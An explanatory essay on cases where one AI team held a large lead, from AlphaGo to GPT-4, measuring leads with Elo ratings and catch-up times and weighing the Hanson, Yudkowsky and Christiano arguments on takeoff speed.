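# Domains where a single AI team held a large lead, from AlphaGo to AlphaFold

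## What counts as a lead, and how to measure one

Occasionally, a single artificial intelligence (AI) team has been far ahead of everyone else at a particular task. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, was far ahead in the board game Go in 2016 with its program AlphaGo, and again in 2020 with AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Both programs are narrow AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones. A narrow domain is such a task, or family of tasks, with its own measure of success.

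By contrast, the leading developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have stayed within weeks or months of one another. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, even the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best private ones by an average of only four months.

A few large leads in single tasks could be read as contradicting that closeness. A single project has pulled far ahead before, so one could do it again, perhaps at something that matters more than a board game. Alternatively, leads of this size may be limited to narrow problems, or to problems that hardly anyone else was working on. Deciding between these readings requires measuring the leads, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing.

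### Some technical vocabulary

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights, or more generally the parameters) until the outputs fit the data. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

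Self-play supplies those rewards without a teacher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. A Go program plays many games against a copy of itself, training reinforces the choices that led to wins, and the improved program becomes the next opponent. The opponent therefore gets stronger along with the learner, and the team can train the program without an outside rival. The team may also have no rival to compare itself with, which causes problems with ratings.

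Outside games, teams usually compare themselves on a benchmark: a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

A team can publish its source code without releasing the trained parameters. Outsiders then have to repeat the training at their own expense, which for a large system may be more than they can afford. If the team releases the parameters, outsiders can skip the training and run the system on their own machines. A reproduction is a system that outsiders rebuild from a published description, with or without the original code and parameters. Rebuilding a system from a paper alone takes much more skill than downloading a file, so it is stronger evidence that outsiders have caught up.

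### Leads over rivals and results ahead of trend

A lead is the distance between the best team and the next best, on a stated measure at a stated date. It can be measured in performance or in time. Epoch AI puts the gap between private and downloadable models at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the whole field slowed down, the same 8-point gap could grow from four months to a year.

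The size of a lead also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and the LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* presents evidence that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

A result is ahead of trend when it comes earlier than past progress suggested. The research group AI Impacts measures how much earlier in years, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, and had been rising by two units a year, reaches 800 with a new development. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the result is 95 years early. This estimate is only as good as the old trend. AI Impacts does not attempt the calculation with fewer than two earlier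 data points, and it does not regard a jump as a clear break when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

A team's lead over its rivals is different from how far it beats expert forecasts, though people often confuse the two. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and specialists expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo was therefore early, but its lead depends on how good the second-best program was in March 2016, which can't be inferred from the experts' surprise. If two teams beat a forecast by a decade in the same week, neither would have a lead. A team could also hold a long lead while progressing at the expected pace if nobody else was working on the problem.

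### One history, three catch-up times

Parity is the point at which a rival equals the leader on the same measure. The leader may have improved since its first result, so the date of parity can depend on whether the rival is compared with that first result or with the leader's latest one.

Suppose that in March 2020 Team A announces a program that identifies birds from recordings of their song. It scores 80% on a standard test, and the next best program scores 60%. Team A reaches 90% in January 2021, then stops improving. Team B publishes a score of 80% in April 2021 and reaches 90% in September 2022. Neither team lets anyone else use its program. In March 2023 a university group releases the code and trained parameters of a program that scores 80%, and birdwatchers can finally run one at home.

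| What a rival has to do | Date | Time since March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Team A's first result (80%) | April 2021 | 13 months |
| Equal Team A's current best (90%) | September 2022 | 30 months |
| Offer others a usable system that equals the first result | March 2023 | 36 months |

Using correct dates, an admirer of Team A will say that its lead lasted three years, while a sceptic will say thirteen months.

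Catch-up time, unless otherwise qualified, means the time from the leader's first public result to a rival's parity with that result. In the birdsong case it is thirteen months. This version is the easiest to date because the target is fixed, but it understates the lead, since Team B was still ten points behind Team A's current ability on the day it reached 80%. Measuring parity with the leader's current best corrects for that, but the result depends heavily on whether the leader keeps improving. If Team A had retired its program in April 2020, Team B would have matched its best in thirteen months by doing the same work. The date when a usable system becomes available depends partly on whether anyone who has a good one wants to give it away, which is as much a business decision as a technical one. If no rival has caught up yet, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

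The same ambiguity appears in real trackers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by taking a downloadable model's release date and subtracting the earliest date on which any private model scored at least as high. By this measure, in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was just 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first private model to reach its index score of 51. The best private model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. How long a downloadable model would need to reach 60 is a different number, and nobody could have known it in June.

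### Whether anyone was trying

The length of a lead is informative only if somebody tried to close it. A lead is uncontested if no serious rival tried to do so. A serious rival is a team with the staff, money and declared aim to match the leader on the same task.

Without Team B in the birdsong story, Team A's first result would stand unmatched for three years, until the university group matched it. If that group had chosen to study frogs instead, the result would stand even longer. But the lead would be longer because so few people wanted to build birdsong programs, and we would learn very little from it about how hard they are to build.

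A serious rival needs both substantial resources and a declared aim of solving the same problem. This excludes a rich laboratory working on something else, and two doctoral students with the right ambition but only one graphics card. The aim has to be declared because outsiders can check a declaration. This requirement misses secret projects and teams that failed without ever mentioning their attempt, so some leads that look uncontested may have had challengers.

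### Elo ratings, and where they stop working

In games the usual measure of a lead is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For *d* = 200 the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76. So a player who is 200 points stronger should collect about 76% of the points, and the conversion table in the rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 400 points gives about 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 99%.

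After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual score and their expected score. For players who have reached 2400, FIDE multiplies that difference by 10. If such a player is rated 200 points above their opponent, they gain 2.4 points for a win and lose 7.6 for a loss.

Large rating gaps are hard to measure because the curve goes flat at the top. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. FIDE's table treats any gap above 735 points as a certain win, so the grandmaster's victory changes neither player's rating. Even a hundred such wins would not show whether the gap was 750 points or 1,500. When one side wins every game, the rating difference cannot strictly be determined, and FIDE enters 800 as a notional figure.

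But much larger gaps appear in print. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) put Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at almost 5,200. Taken literally, this means that Ke would score about one point in every 5,000 games, which is more than anyone is going to play to test it.

Such figures can come from adding up smaller gaps. If each version scores 76% against the one before it, then after eight steps the newest version is rated 1,600 points above the oldest, even though the two may never have played each other. The sum is valid only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C, and by the margin that the ratings predict.

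Go programs can't always be ranked in a consistent order of strength. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight programs: seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an outside program, Zen. Three of the eight beat one another in a circle. The AlphaGo variant with a policy network, which proposes moves, beat Zen every time. Zen won 60% of its games against the variant with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and that variant won 70% of its games against the policy-network variant. The Elo ratings had the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Without Zen, this circle disappears, and the two remaining AlphaGo variants appear to have a consistent order.

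When a rating list contains only versions of one system, the versions may share blind spots that none of them can exploit, and a new version may gain points from habits of the old one that no outside opponent has. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that adding many copies of an opponent that an agent beats inflates the agent's rating, and successive versions of one program can be close to copies. They concede that there may be little choice for systems far beyond human level, which can only really be tested against each other.

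DeepMind's David Silver gave a similar warning in 2017 at the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, China. He said the version of AlphaGo that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol could give its predecessor three handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. But he added, as Okun reported from the summit, that these stones do not necessarily convert into handicaps against humans. Professional players suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up. Internal ratings are still decent evidence that the new version beats the old one, but they are a poor guide to how far it is from a rival who has played neither.

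### Beating a champion is not beating a rival

AlphaGo's fame rests on its 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016. The match gave a rough measure of the gap between AlphaGo and Lee. A score of 80% corresponds to a rating difference of 240 points in FIDE's table. If Lee had won one more game, the difference would have been 72 points, and if he had lost all five, there would have been no figure. The result doesn't measure AlphaGo's lead over other programs, because none took part.

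A program's distance from the human champion can be very different from its lead over the next best program. Suppose the champion is rated 3,500 and two programs are rated 3,700 and 3,690. Either would probably beat the champion in a match, and the team that arranges one first will get the publicity, though only 10 points separate the programs. Now suppose the best program is rated 3,400 and the next best 2,400. The better program will probably lose to the champion, but its team has a lead of 1,000 points over its nearest rival.

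## The view that one team can pull far ahead

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated on a blog whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could become far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected a change more like the Industrial Revolution, which, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, did not happen at any single moment.

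Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on what makes a lead large. In posts later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson wrote that leads grow when some competitors have far more resources than others, when winning one round helps a team win the next, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. They shrink when competitors can see each other's work or need parts from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. An AI that helps design its successor would be an example.

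### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play and became the strongest version of AlphaGo so far. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this result as evidence for his side of the debate.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with DeepMind's decision to leave human Go knowledge out of AlphaGo Zero. Over centuries, Go players have worked out tactics and joseki (standard sequences of moves, usually in the corners), which experts teach to children from an early age. The original AlphaGo had learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and its own games, and it played better. If an AI needs a large stock of accumulated knowledge, a newcomer can't easily overtake everyone who has been collecting it, but in Go a newcomer could do without that knowledge. Yudkowsky recalled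 saying in the debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought the result supported this.

Hanson put great weight on accumulated knowledge. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world into a database by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc because today's leading systems don't need it.

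AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than its predecessors. It replaced their separate networks for proposing moves and judging positions with a single network, and it dropped the board features that programmers had chosen by hand. As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson had doubted that a system's overall design, or architecture, mattered much compared with knowledge and specialised components.

This simplicity let DeepMind build AlphaGo Zero without a long list of suppliers, so the suppliers' pace did not limit DeepMind's. Hanson had expected AI companies to buy many of their parts from specialists, much as carmakers buy brakes and gearboxes. A carmaker can't get very far ahead by fitting better brakes if its rivals can order the same ones.

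Yudkowsky suggested two reasons why other laboratories might be unable to build the same thing right away. Google had Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), custom chips that were not generally available, and DeepMind may have had unusual expertise in using publicly known ideas. One such idea was the residual network, a design for networks with many layers that Microsoft researchers published in 2015.

These two obstacles would produce different kinds of lead. A rival can get around a shortage of chips by spending money or waiting for better hardware. Expertise spreads through papers and departing employees, but how long that takes is much harder to estimate. Simplicity also explains how a team gets ahead better than it explains how the team stays there, because if DeepMind could do without a network of suppliers and a library of human games, so could anyone who copied it.

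The last part of the argument is about speed. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. In 2008 Yudkowsky had based his case for rapid progress mostly on self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero did not improve itself in that sense, because self-play made it better at Go but DeepMind's staff still did the work of designing better Go programs. He concluded that improving and simplifying an architecture can be enough to produce gains that look like foom. This is evidence that the result was ahead of trend, but not that DeepMind had a lead over its rivals.

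One objection is that Go is a closed system. Its rules are complete, and a program can generate as many games as its computers have time for, whereas a program learning about medicine or politics must wait for data from the real world. Yudkowsky granted this but pointed out that humans had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn the game. He argued that anyone who expects the messiness of the world to slow AI down should write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

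Yudkowsky also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But Hanson's side expected progress to be slow, specific to each domain and dependent on a large market even once AI had humanlike generality. Yudkowsky thought that if they were right, a program without that generality should not have advanced as AlphaGo did.

Yet he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo either, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He said reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was.

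Evidence favours whichever view made it more probable, even if it was unlikely under both. Suppose that AlphaGo's timing had a 10% chance under Yudkowsky's view and a 2% chance under Hanson's. The result should then shift the odds between the two views by a factor of five towards Yudkowsky's, even though he would have bet against it at even money. These numbers are invented, and without probabilities from before the event, nobody can say whether the right factor is five or one, which would mean no shift.

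### Who should have been surprised

That problem came up again in September 2021, when Yudkowsky commented on an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky wrote that the essay convinced the same sort of person who had accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 and was then unprepared for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a language model that could attempt many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. AlphaFold 2 was the version of DeepMind's protein program that gained the large lead. Yudkowsky argued that if progress were smooth, somebody else should have had a system 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it.

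Yudkowsky argued that having most of a technology often doesn't give you most of the results. AlphaGo contained only a small amount of innovation compared with everything AI researchers already knew, yet it broke the trend in Go. Similarly, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A rival may therefore know nearly everything the leader knows and still achieve very little. Yudkowsky thought the pieces of AlphaFold 2 could probably be found scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to put them together.

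Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go, and he expected the most important AI technologies to attract far more money. Yudkowsky replied that people may invest heavily in a field and still miss the approach that works. Companies were spending billions on software before AlphaGo, but he said no other team of about 15 people with access to a corporation's chips was trying to build a similar system. The Wright brothers' spending was also a tiny part of what the world spent on transport.

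This reply considerably strengthens the view by allowing for a large lead even in an industry full of rich competitors. But it also makes the view harder to test, because after almost any breakthrough, one can describe the winning approach so narrowly that nobody else was pursuing it.

The three examples also don't support the same argument. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enormous amount of human writing, and AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 may be evidence about speed, but only AlphaGo Zero is a case of a newcomer discarding human knowledge and doing better without it.

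Christiano denied that the events had embarrassed him. He said that AlphaGo had not surprised him much and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He objected to Yudkowsky's claiming a successful track record after the fact, and asked him to name events in advance that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised in hindsight was no better, and asked whether Christiano had gone on record about Go before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky said his own view was that a trend might continue or break, which made it hard to extract a forecast.

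Christiano suggested scoring his and Yudkowsky's forecasts of unlikely events. If Yudkowsky thinks strange things happen often, he might give each of five such events a 20% chance, while Christiano gives each 5%. If the events are independent and none of them happens, the odds shift towards Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4. If exactly one happens, they shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. Five forecasts would not settle much, but the result could count against either of them.

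They eventually found one suitable question, whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or higher, while Christiano first said 4% and later perhaps 8%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Using Christiano's later figure, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two.

Go offers a rough check on how surprised a believer in gradual progress should have been. Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year before DeepMind arrived, and that its best system of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of trend. He lowered this to about ten years to allow for extra hardware and for the inflated ratings that self-play can produce.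 He first placed the early AlphaGo fairly close to the trend and attributed most of the excess to later versions, but then admitted that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level. A ten-year jump is hard to fit into a view that sudden jumps are rare, even if they are less rare in problems that have attracted little money.

Forecasters outside the debate were somewhat surprised by AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median estimate of the chance that a program would beat a top Go player in 2016 was around 30% until DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, then rose to 90%. Hints from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, may have raised even the earlier estimate. From early 2019, forecasters thought there was a more than 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031, so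 they probably expected something like AlphaFold 2, but not so early.

### What the cases can test

None of this measures a lead over rivals. Yudkowsky's position rests partly on two claims about such leads, which the history of AI can test. One is that a small team can stay years ahead of everyone else. The other is that rivals cannot easily rebuild the leader's system, even once they know it works.

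AlphaGo and AlphaFold did not design their successors, so they lack the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky emphasized in 2008. He compares the threshold for self-improving AI to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies away, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. The two piles may differ only slightly in design, but you could observe the first for years without learning what the second would do. Similarly, the length of AlphaGo's lead over its rivals can neither rule out foom nor show that it is coming.

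In the debate, Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them, because every project had its own incompatible architecture. General-purpose AI already provides some evidence against this, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges him clearly wrong. Most of the field has converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the Transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, text and images alike. The review also finds that computing power has mattered much more than he expected, which helps any rival with enough money but may shut out a university group. A narrow system with an unusual design could still be harder to copy, so the individual cases are worth checking.

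The first claim is hard to refute because the claim is only that a team *can* lead by years, which a single example would prove, however many other leads were short. It is useful for forecasting only if long leads are reasonably common where serious rivals are trying to close them. Several contested leads of two years or more would be evidence that they are, but it would count against the claim if such rivals usually matched the leader's first result within a year. An uncontested lead of any length should count for neither side. A lead that ends as soon as a rival buys comparable hardware is better evidence for the importance of money than for the importance of a small team's insight.

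The claim about rebuilding would be hard to defend if outsiders with fewer people and less money repeatedly built an equally strong system from a published description within about a year. It would be even harder to defend if they used ordinary chips, because then neither Google's hardware nor DeepMind's private expertise could have been much of a barrier.

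## The view that large leads belong to narrow or neglected problems

Hanson and Christiano can accept that AlphaGo was a large jump and still doubt that one team will get far ahead in building AI that can do most human work. Hanson's reason is that such an AI would have to be good at a very wide range of tasks, and Christiano's is that many companies would by then be spending huge sums on the same goal.

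These two arguments are easy to mix up because Go was both narrow and neglected. They lead to different conclusions about a narrow problem that attracts a lot of money, or a broad one that attracts little.

| | Little money, few people | A lot of money, many people |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow problem | Both arguments allow a large lead | Hanson's allows a large lead, Christiano's predicts a small one |
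| Broad problem | Hanson's predicts a small lead, Christiano's allows a large one | Both predict a small lead |

Go before AlphaGo was a narrow problem that had received little investment, while today's general-purpose models are broad and heavily funded. Because the two cases differ in both respects, comparing them can't show whether breadth or investment matters more.

### Hanson's argument from breadth

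Hanson calls innovation lumpy when a few big advances account for much of the gain. He thinks big lumps are rare and that most progress comes from many small improvements, which people usually find through practice, not theory. But a small team working in secret might still make a single product, such as a washing machine, far better than anyone else's. A country makes thousands of products, so one advance hardly changes its total output, and countries grow more steadily than firms do. Secrecy also works less well for a country, which would hurt itself badly by cutting itself off from everyone else's ideas.

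In Hanson's view, software follows the same pattern. A Go program is like a typical product, where a big advance by a small team wouldn't be very unusual. An operating system does far more things, so it takes a much larger team, and each new idea makes less difference to the whole. An AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a country than a washing machine. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none of them fully general. Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised a similar conversation, in which he said that complex systems usually improve through small changes to many details and that the brain is probably such a system.

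Progress can come from many separate improvements, even within one game. Arimaa is a board game that its inventor designed to be hard for computers. By one account, the program that beat the best human players had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many smaller ones made up the rest.

A simple model shows why breadth should shrink leads. Suppose a system's value is the sum of N components, such as translation, programming and medical diagnosis. For each component, the teams' results have an average of μ and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ. Suppose also that a team's success at one component says nothing about its success at the others. The average total is then Nμ. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard deviation of the total is √N × σ. Dividing one by the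 other gives the relative spread:

relative spread = (√N × σ) / (N × μ) = (σ/μ) × 1/√N

If σ is half of μ, the relative spread is 50% for one component, 10% for 25 and 5% for 100. A team two standard deviations above average would have a system 100% better than average with one component, 20% better with 25 and 10% better with 100.

The weak point is the assumption that the components improve independently. One architecture could improve them all at once, and Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened in human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his argument that natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and that the same brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, without separate selection for physics, chemistry and metallurgy.

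In the model, this means that a team with good results on one component tends to have good results on the others. If every pair of components has a correlation of ρ, the relative spread becomes

(σ/μ) × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

With a modest correlation of 0.25, the spread is about 26% for 25 components and 25% for 100. Adding more components barely reduces the spread, because averaging removes the luck specific to each component but leaves the luck they share. A team two standard deviations ahead would be about 50% better than average even with 100 components.

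However, an architecture gives its inventor a lead only while competitors lack it. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. When everyone adopts an improvement, the average team improves along with the leader. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on an advance that is both very general and hard for others to copy. Hanson thinks the central claim of anyone who expects a local foom is that small teams that share little will find advances far more general and lumpy than past ones, perhaps because those advances rest more on mathematics and basic theory.

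Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects AI to take the form of many services that each do limited jobs. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson describes this view as an argument about lumpy tasks, while his own is about lumpy innovation. Even if one enormous system did every job, its owner would not get far ahead if the improvements were small and came from many places.

### The data Hanson asked for

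Hanson did not think AlphaGo Zero should change many minds. One unusually large earthquake is weak evidence about how often large earthquakes happen, and he thought the same was true of one large advance in AI, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

He challenged his opponents to compile a dataset of software projects and innovations, recording how much of the economy each one affected, how general it was and how much it improved on what came before. They could then look for a group of AI programs with unusually large and general gains. They could also use the data to estimate numerically the chance that a small team ends up with much of the value of general AI. Nobody appears to have compiled such a dataset.

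Later Hanson proposed a shortcut using citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most academic fields. If machine learning advanced in unusually big lumps, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations, which Hanson did not expect to find. But he noticed that if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field, and not on the size of its advance, the distributions would look alike however lumpy each field's progress was. The test also can't detect advances that a company keeps secret, which are the ones most likely to give it a lead.

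The closest substitute may be a count in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Across technology in general, it reports about five verified cases in which a single advance was worth more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts knew of several other likely cases and had not finished looking. The count suggests that large jumps are rare, but it measures results ahead of trend, not leads over rivals. It also excludes cases where a measure rises from zero for the first time, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and Yudkowsky's favourite examples are of that kind.

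### Christiano's argument from investment

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to low prior investment in computer Go. When investment is low, many fairly obvious improvements go untried, and a well-funded team can then make years' worth of them in a short time. In a crowded field, somebody has probably tried the easy improvements already. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that even the early version of AlphaGo took much more engineering effort than any previous Go program, so he found it unsurprising that a prototype won.

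Christiano contrasts an innovation with an industry. An innovation starts with a few people and a crude product. It may improve very quickly, but it doesn't matter much to the economy because it isn't yet very good. As it gets better, it attracts money and people, and progress becomes steadier. The Wright Flyer had to improve enormously before it was of much use, and by the time aircraft mattered, aviation was an industry. Christiano thinks the uselessness of early aircraft also explains why so few people were working on them. If he's right, a technology rarely has large effects while only one small team is pursuing it.

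He thought deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had already made this transition by 2021. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was a prototype that changed people's expectations very quickly. By 2021, new ideas were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size, so a company without the latest idea could often make up for it by training a larger model.

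Christiano responds similarly to the example of the human brain. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a fairly simple change might have made them much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. Its sales would soar once it hired salespeople, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to miss fewer improvements of that size.

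Yudkowsky doubts that investors have that much foresight. During the same conversation, markets were falling over the troubles of the Chinese property developer Evergrande, which he had read about several weeks earlier. He thought they had reacted late and abruptly, even though financial markets have more participants and lower barriers to entry than the AI industry. If he is right, the promise of enormous profits doesn't guarantee that investors will fund the right AI project before it succeeds.

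His broader answer is that AI may arrive as an innovation. He accepts, much as Hanson argues, that world output grows smoothly because it is the sum of so many things. But he expects AI to have little effect on that total until it can bypass the rest of the economy. On this view, AI could become important without first being a steady industry for a long time.

Christiano conceded that the atomic bomb depended more on innovation than almost any other technology, but said it was not the work of a small outsider. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky replied that he expected general AI to be different even from nuclear weapons. Christiano could accept that as a position, but again asked for a prediction that would test it in advance.

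Christiano's argument also has an exception. He thought progress could be extremely fast if hardly anyone had been working on AI that improves AI and Google then started spending $10 billion on it. So his argument is reassuring only while companies are spending heavily on the capability that turns out to matter.

### How close general-purpose models have been

General-purpose AI is a broad and crowded field, so it can be used to check this view. Epoch AI ranks general-purpose models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

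These figures are for individual models, so they make the companies look more evenly matched than they were. A company that replaces its own best model still leads. In Epoch AI's data, four OpenAI models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) held first place in succession for about seven months in 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them that November, and OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later.

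Still, the margins were small. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, it scored about five points more than any other company's model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Anthropic closed nearly all of that gap in less than seven weeks with Claude Fable 5.

It is unclear whether Fable 5 took the lead. ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had placed it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but it is 0.3 points behind in the scores used for the study of GPT-4's lead. Both models have uncertainty ranges of about 158 to 170. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some of the 17 changes may be noise.

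Later results look similar. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 166, which put Google about eleven weeks behind at the usual rate of progress. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) lists new flagship models from all three companies within ten days in November. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then topped the ECI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Zvi reported in *AI #195* that their scores matched.

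The overall leader has not always led in every area. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model a record score of 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. This fits Hanson's view that separate strengths partly cancel out, although the differences are only a few points.

Teams further back have lagged by only months. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that downloadable models trail by an average of four months, up from three in October 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

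Hanson and Christiano would both predict all this, so it supports their shared conclusion without favouring either argument. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who can reply that the decisive innovation hasn't happened yet.

### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 doesn't fit this view well. It was a broad system, and Google and Anthropic were serious rivals, yet neither passed it on the ECI for almost a year. Breadth alone evidently doesn't keep the leading teams within weeks of one another.

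GPT-4's lead may have lasted longer than later leads partly because the field was moving more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training, the kind available in 2023, improved by about 6 points a year. If that rate applied during GPT-4's lead, its 352 days were equivalent to about 5.8 points. At the later rate of 14 points a year, rivals would have closed that gap in about five months, which would still be the longest lead in the data.

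Christiano's argument fits the case of GPT-4 better than Hanson's does. If rivals only began to spend heavily after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, they would have needed time to hire people, buy chips and train models, and later leads should have been shorter. Later leads were shorter, but faster progress or the spread of OpenAI's methods would also have shortened them. To separate these explanations, you'd need to know what each company spent in 2022 and 2023.

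GPT-4's lead is also weak support for Yudkowsky's view. Anthropic passed GPT-4 in just under a year, far short of the multi-year lead his view allows, and no later model has led for nearly as long. The ECI doesn't cover models released before 2023, so it can't show whether such leads used to be common.

### What would tell the views apart

Hanson expects single products to jump now and then, so a long lead in a narrow field fits his view. Such a lead is a problem for Christiano's view only if well-funded teams were trying to close it. If three rich companies had spent five years failing to match AlphaGo, Christiano would have to explain why their money had so little effect, while Hanson could say that Go is only one product.

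Yudkowsky thinks large leads can survive in crowded fields, while Christiano expects leads to shrink as rivals arrive. A useful test would compare similar problems with different numbers of serious rivals, or earlier and later years of one field as more rivals enter. If leads last just as long after funding increases, that would seriously weaken Christiano's argument.

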